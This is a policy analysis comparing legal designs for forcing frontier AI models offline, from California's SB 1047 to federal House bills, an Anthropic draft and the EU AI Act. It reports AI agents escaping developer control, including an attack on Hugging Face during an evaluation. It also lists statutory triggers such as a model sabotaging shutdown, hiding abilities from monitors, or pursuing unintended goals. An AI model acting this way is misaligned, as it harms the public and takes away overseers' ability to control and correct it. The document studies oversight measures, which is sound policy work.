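The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) required that, before training a covered model, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Covered models were generally those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies and altered versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer had to be able to stop every copy on servers it owned or rented, but not a copy that a stranger had downloaded.

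The bill required the developer to write down in advance when it would use the switch, and to consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. It gave no state official a general power to order a shutdown. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue and ask for an injunction, so the state would have needed a judge's approval before forcing a shutdown. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model also had to be able to cut off the customer. The role the 2026 report gives internet and power companies is a cruder version of that duty.

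People who release open weights, or build on them, were among the bill's loudest opponents. An early draft did not clearly exempt copies on other people's machines from the shutdown requirement. Developers objected that they could not switch those copies off, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the definition of a shutdown. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later delete, but the final bill did not require anyone to delete downloaded copies.

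Meta raised a stronger objection, that companies could not release open models without taking on unacceptable legal risk. The bill required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model whose derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that released its weights would have had no duty to shut down other people's copies, but it could still have been held responsible for harm those copies caused. A cautious company would therefore have been safest keeping its weights private.

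In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected to how the bill chose models, not to its shutdown requirement. It chose them by size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict rules even for basic tasks, while a small, dangerous one would have escaped them. He feared this would give the public a "false sense of security". Two years later, Anthropic made much the same complaint about Newsom's own kill-switch idea.

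### How the idea came back

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Li led the resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. It favored disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It did not recommend that developers be able to shut models down or that the state be able to order a shutdown. Li's earlier opposition may partly explain this. But the group also declined to support or oppose particular bills, and it thought policymakers needed better evidence, which disclosure would help supply.

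A July 2025 draft of SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, revived a small part of the idea. It would have made large developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, and a company that couldn't would have complied by saying so. The final text dropped this requirement. It makes large developers describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they may mention shutdown there but don't have to.

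In 2024 the two sides mostly debated what future models might do, but by late 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped its control dozens of times. The Commerce Department's June order showed that the federal government would force a model offline without a law written for the purpose, which gave companies a reason to want a proper procedure. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported shutdown controls by October 2026. Anthropic, which had asked Wiener to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, was by then proposing court orders to block models.

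### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official act first and the company appeal afterwards, as California's proposal would. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

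Unlike California's trigger, the bill's trigger looks backwards. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which can be any of these:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
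- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

This spares the official from having to forecast a catastrophe, but it leaves a serious gap. If evaluators found that a popular model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, California could act once an attack looked imminent, while the Secretary would probably have to wait until people had died. The last item on the list is too broad, because it requires no harm. An agent that misread its instructions and reorganized the wrong folder could count as having pursued an unintended goal.

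The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion could have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI said happened during "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a test stops being controlled once the agents get out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". California would do better to exclude only conduct that stays inside the test.

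The bill's rules for the order itself are better. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so it could suspend one account or stop the whole model. CISA would also have to consider requiring developers to keep intermediate controls, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. Preserving the weights would allow engineers to study the fault and a court to undo a mistaken order.

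The company would have only a weak appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, which is the reverse of the federal rule on suspect food. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

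The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, which is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine and keep selling. The Secretary could also ask the Justice Department to seek a court order, which executives would find harder to ignore.

Coverage depends on revenue, as in SB 53. A company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and must offer it to others. The definition includes companies that operate someone else's model, so the Secretary could send an order directly to a large cloud host. But a developer could argue that a model it had never released was not covered, even though OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing.

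### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, contains the most detailed emergency power of these proposals. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Commerce Secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, or restrict it for particular users or purposes. The power would apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

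The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 and defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A model with a small but steady chance of causing a disaster would pose a "present" risk, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. Copying this definition would worsen the similar drafting problem in California's wording.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The Secretary would also have to state in every order what would end it, which the Commerce Department apparently did not do in its June letter.

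A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer could see the evidence, and the Secretary would have to show that it was adequate. A final order could follow, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A Secretary who let a provisional order lapse might never have to defend it in court. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before a judge saw the evidence. A full 45-day halt to all Anthropic's sales would cost it about $8.3 billion in revenue. The New York racing case suggests that a court might find such a long wait unconstitutional, although the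 bill at least sets a deadline for the department's decision.

The bill deals best with renamed and altered models. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers any version that somebody makes by changing, compressing or merging the halted model's weights. It also covers new models that a developer trains largely on the halted model's output after receiving the order, so the developer could not comply by replacing a dangerous model with a close imitation.

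However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company hosting the model for the developer would probably fall into the last group, but a criminal who had downloaded the weights a year earlier would not. Disobeying the order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day and, if the disobedience was willful, up to 10 years in prison.

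The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says that an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. That is a long time if the threat is imminent. An IVO could telephone within an hour of identifying such a risk and send its evidence later.

The sponsors have updated the bill since July. The Bureau of AI reports that the new version would create an Office of AI Security, guarantee IVOs a place inside the laboratories and penalize companies for near misses.

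The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, the day after Newsom released California's report. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". "Serious" could include harms well below SB 53's thresholds, while "immediate" sounds stricter than "imminent". The announcement promises due process but does not name the official who would act or the court that would review the decision. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

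### Judges and training runs

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft federal bill in Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, but only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order one. The threat would have to be imminent, meet much the same casualty or damage thresholds as SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

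Under the draft, no other department, agency or officer may suspend a model. If that included state officials, it would rule out California's shutdown order. A similar provision in the FRONTIER Act applies only to officers of the United States.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 10 June that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Amodei had also complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its lead. That suspicion is reasonable, but less persuasive against a power that the government could use on Anthropic itself.

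In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed that the government be able to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

Stopping a training run has clear advantages over stopping a finished model, because no hospital depends on the new model yet and no customer has a copy. The developer loses time and expensive computing, but OpenAI's 11-day pause in September suggests that a large company can bear that. Evidence of danger would be harder to get, since an official would have to judge a model that was still incomplete. SB 1047 included training in its definition of a full shutdown.

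California's shutdown order might apply to training too, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development. But the closest equivalent to Amodei's proposed wait is the report's standby power to cap automated AI research. That power would let the state slow the whole field of research without having to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

### The European Union's power

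The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the union's executive body, tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 calls this a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For large companies, the maximum fine therefore rises with revenue, unlike the fixed daily fines in the American bills.

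The Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate", a much looser test than California's. It doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, or even that the model poses a systemic risk, because the power also serves to enforce ordinary duties. The act does give the Commission ways to get better evidence. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it about a model, and it can then evaluate the model itself. It can also open talks with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding.

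Providers normally have at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards, as California would. A provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model in the four months since. It is too soon to conclude much, especially since food regulators in the United States waited seven years to use their recall power.

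The Commission's power applies to the European market, which limits its use in an emergency. The Commission could make a developer withdraw a chatbot from Europe while the same model kept running in Texas, where its agents could still attack a bank in Paris. It would also have trouble stopping an internal test of a model that was not yet on sale. A recall can in principle cover copies customers already have, but in practice it would not reach downloaded weights.

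### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | What must stop | Review | Copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's proposal | Imminent threat that the developer "cannot or will not" address | The state; office not specified | The model | In court, after the model stops | Not specified in published accounts |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | Training, the model and its derivatives | None needed, since no official gives an order | Excluded |
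| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Whatever is proportionate | By the Secretary within 5 days; appeals court | No separate rule; large hosts may be covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | All or part of development, deployment or internal use | Inside the department first; in court after a final order | Altered versions covered, but strangers not bound |
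| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not specified in the announcement | Dangerous models | Due process promised | Not specified in the announcement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Release or use | Before the model stops | Not specified in press accounts |
| Amodei's November outline | Risky training | The government | The training run | Not specified in accounts of the plan | Usually none exist yet |
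| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Availability in the EU | Usually a hearing first; courts afterwards | Recall possible in law, but not for downloads |

California's proposal differs much more from what the White House has done than from the bills in Congress. The Governor of California calls the report's approach "a distinctive model" because it would replace Washington's voluntary commitments with binding rules. The requirement that a model can be stopped comes from SB 1047 and also appears in the AI Kill Switch Act. Both House bills also include an immediate order from an official, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are also concerned with imminent catastrophe. Like the EU, California would let officials require a repair instead of a withdrawal.

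The most unusual feature of California's proposal is its two orders, which carry different rights of appeal. Under the House bills, by contrast, even a minor emergency restriction would take effect before a court reviewed it. California's arrangement is fairer to developers in ordinary disputes and reserves the harshest procedure for the worst dangers.

But California's proposal handles an urgent, narrow problem badly. If a new feature were letting AI agents break into hospital computer systems and the developer refused to turn it off, a federal official under either House bill could disable that feature immediately. Based on the published descriptions, a California official would have to either stop the whole model or wait for a court to rule on the repair. California could avoid this by adopting the AI Kill Switch Act's proportionality rule, so that a shutdown order could apply to one feature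 or group of users. The risk containment protocol would already give developers the tools to comply.

California's "cannot or will not" condition is also stricter than anything in the other designs. The FRONTIER Act usually gives a developer a chance to fix the problem, but expressly lets the Secretary act even when a fix is available. The condition in California's proposal rewards companies for acting quickly and should make them more willing to call the state while they still have the problem under control.
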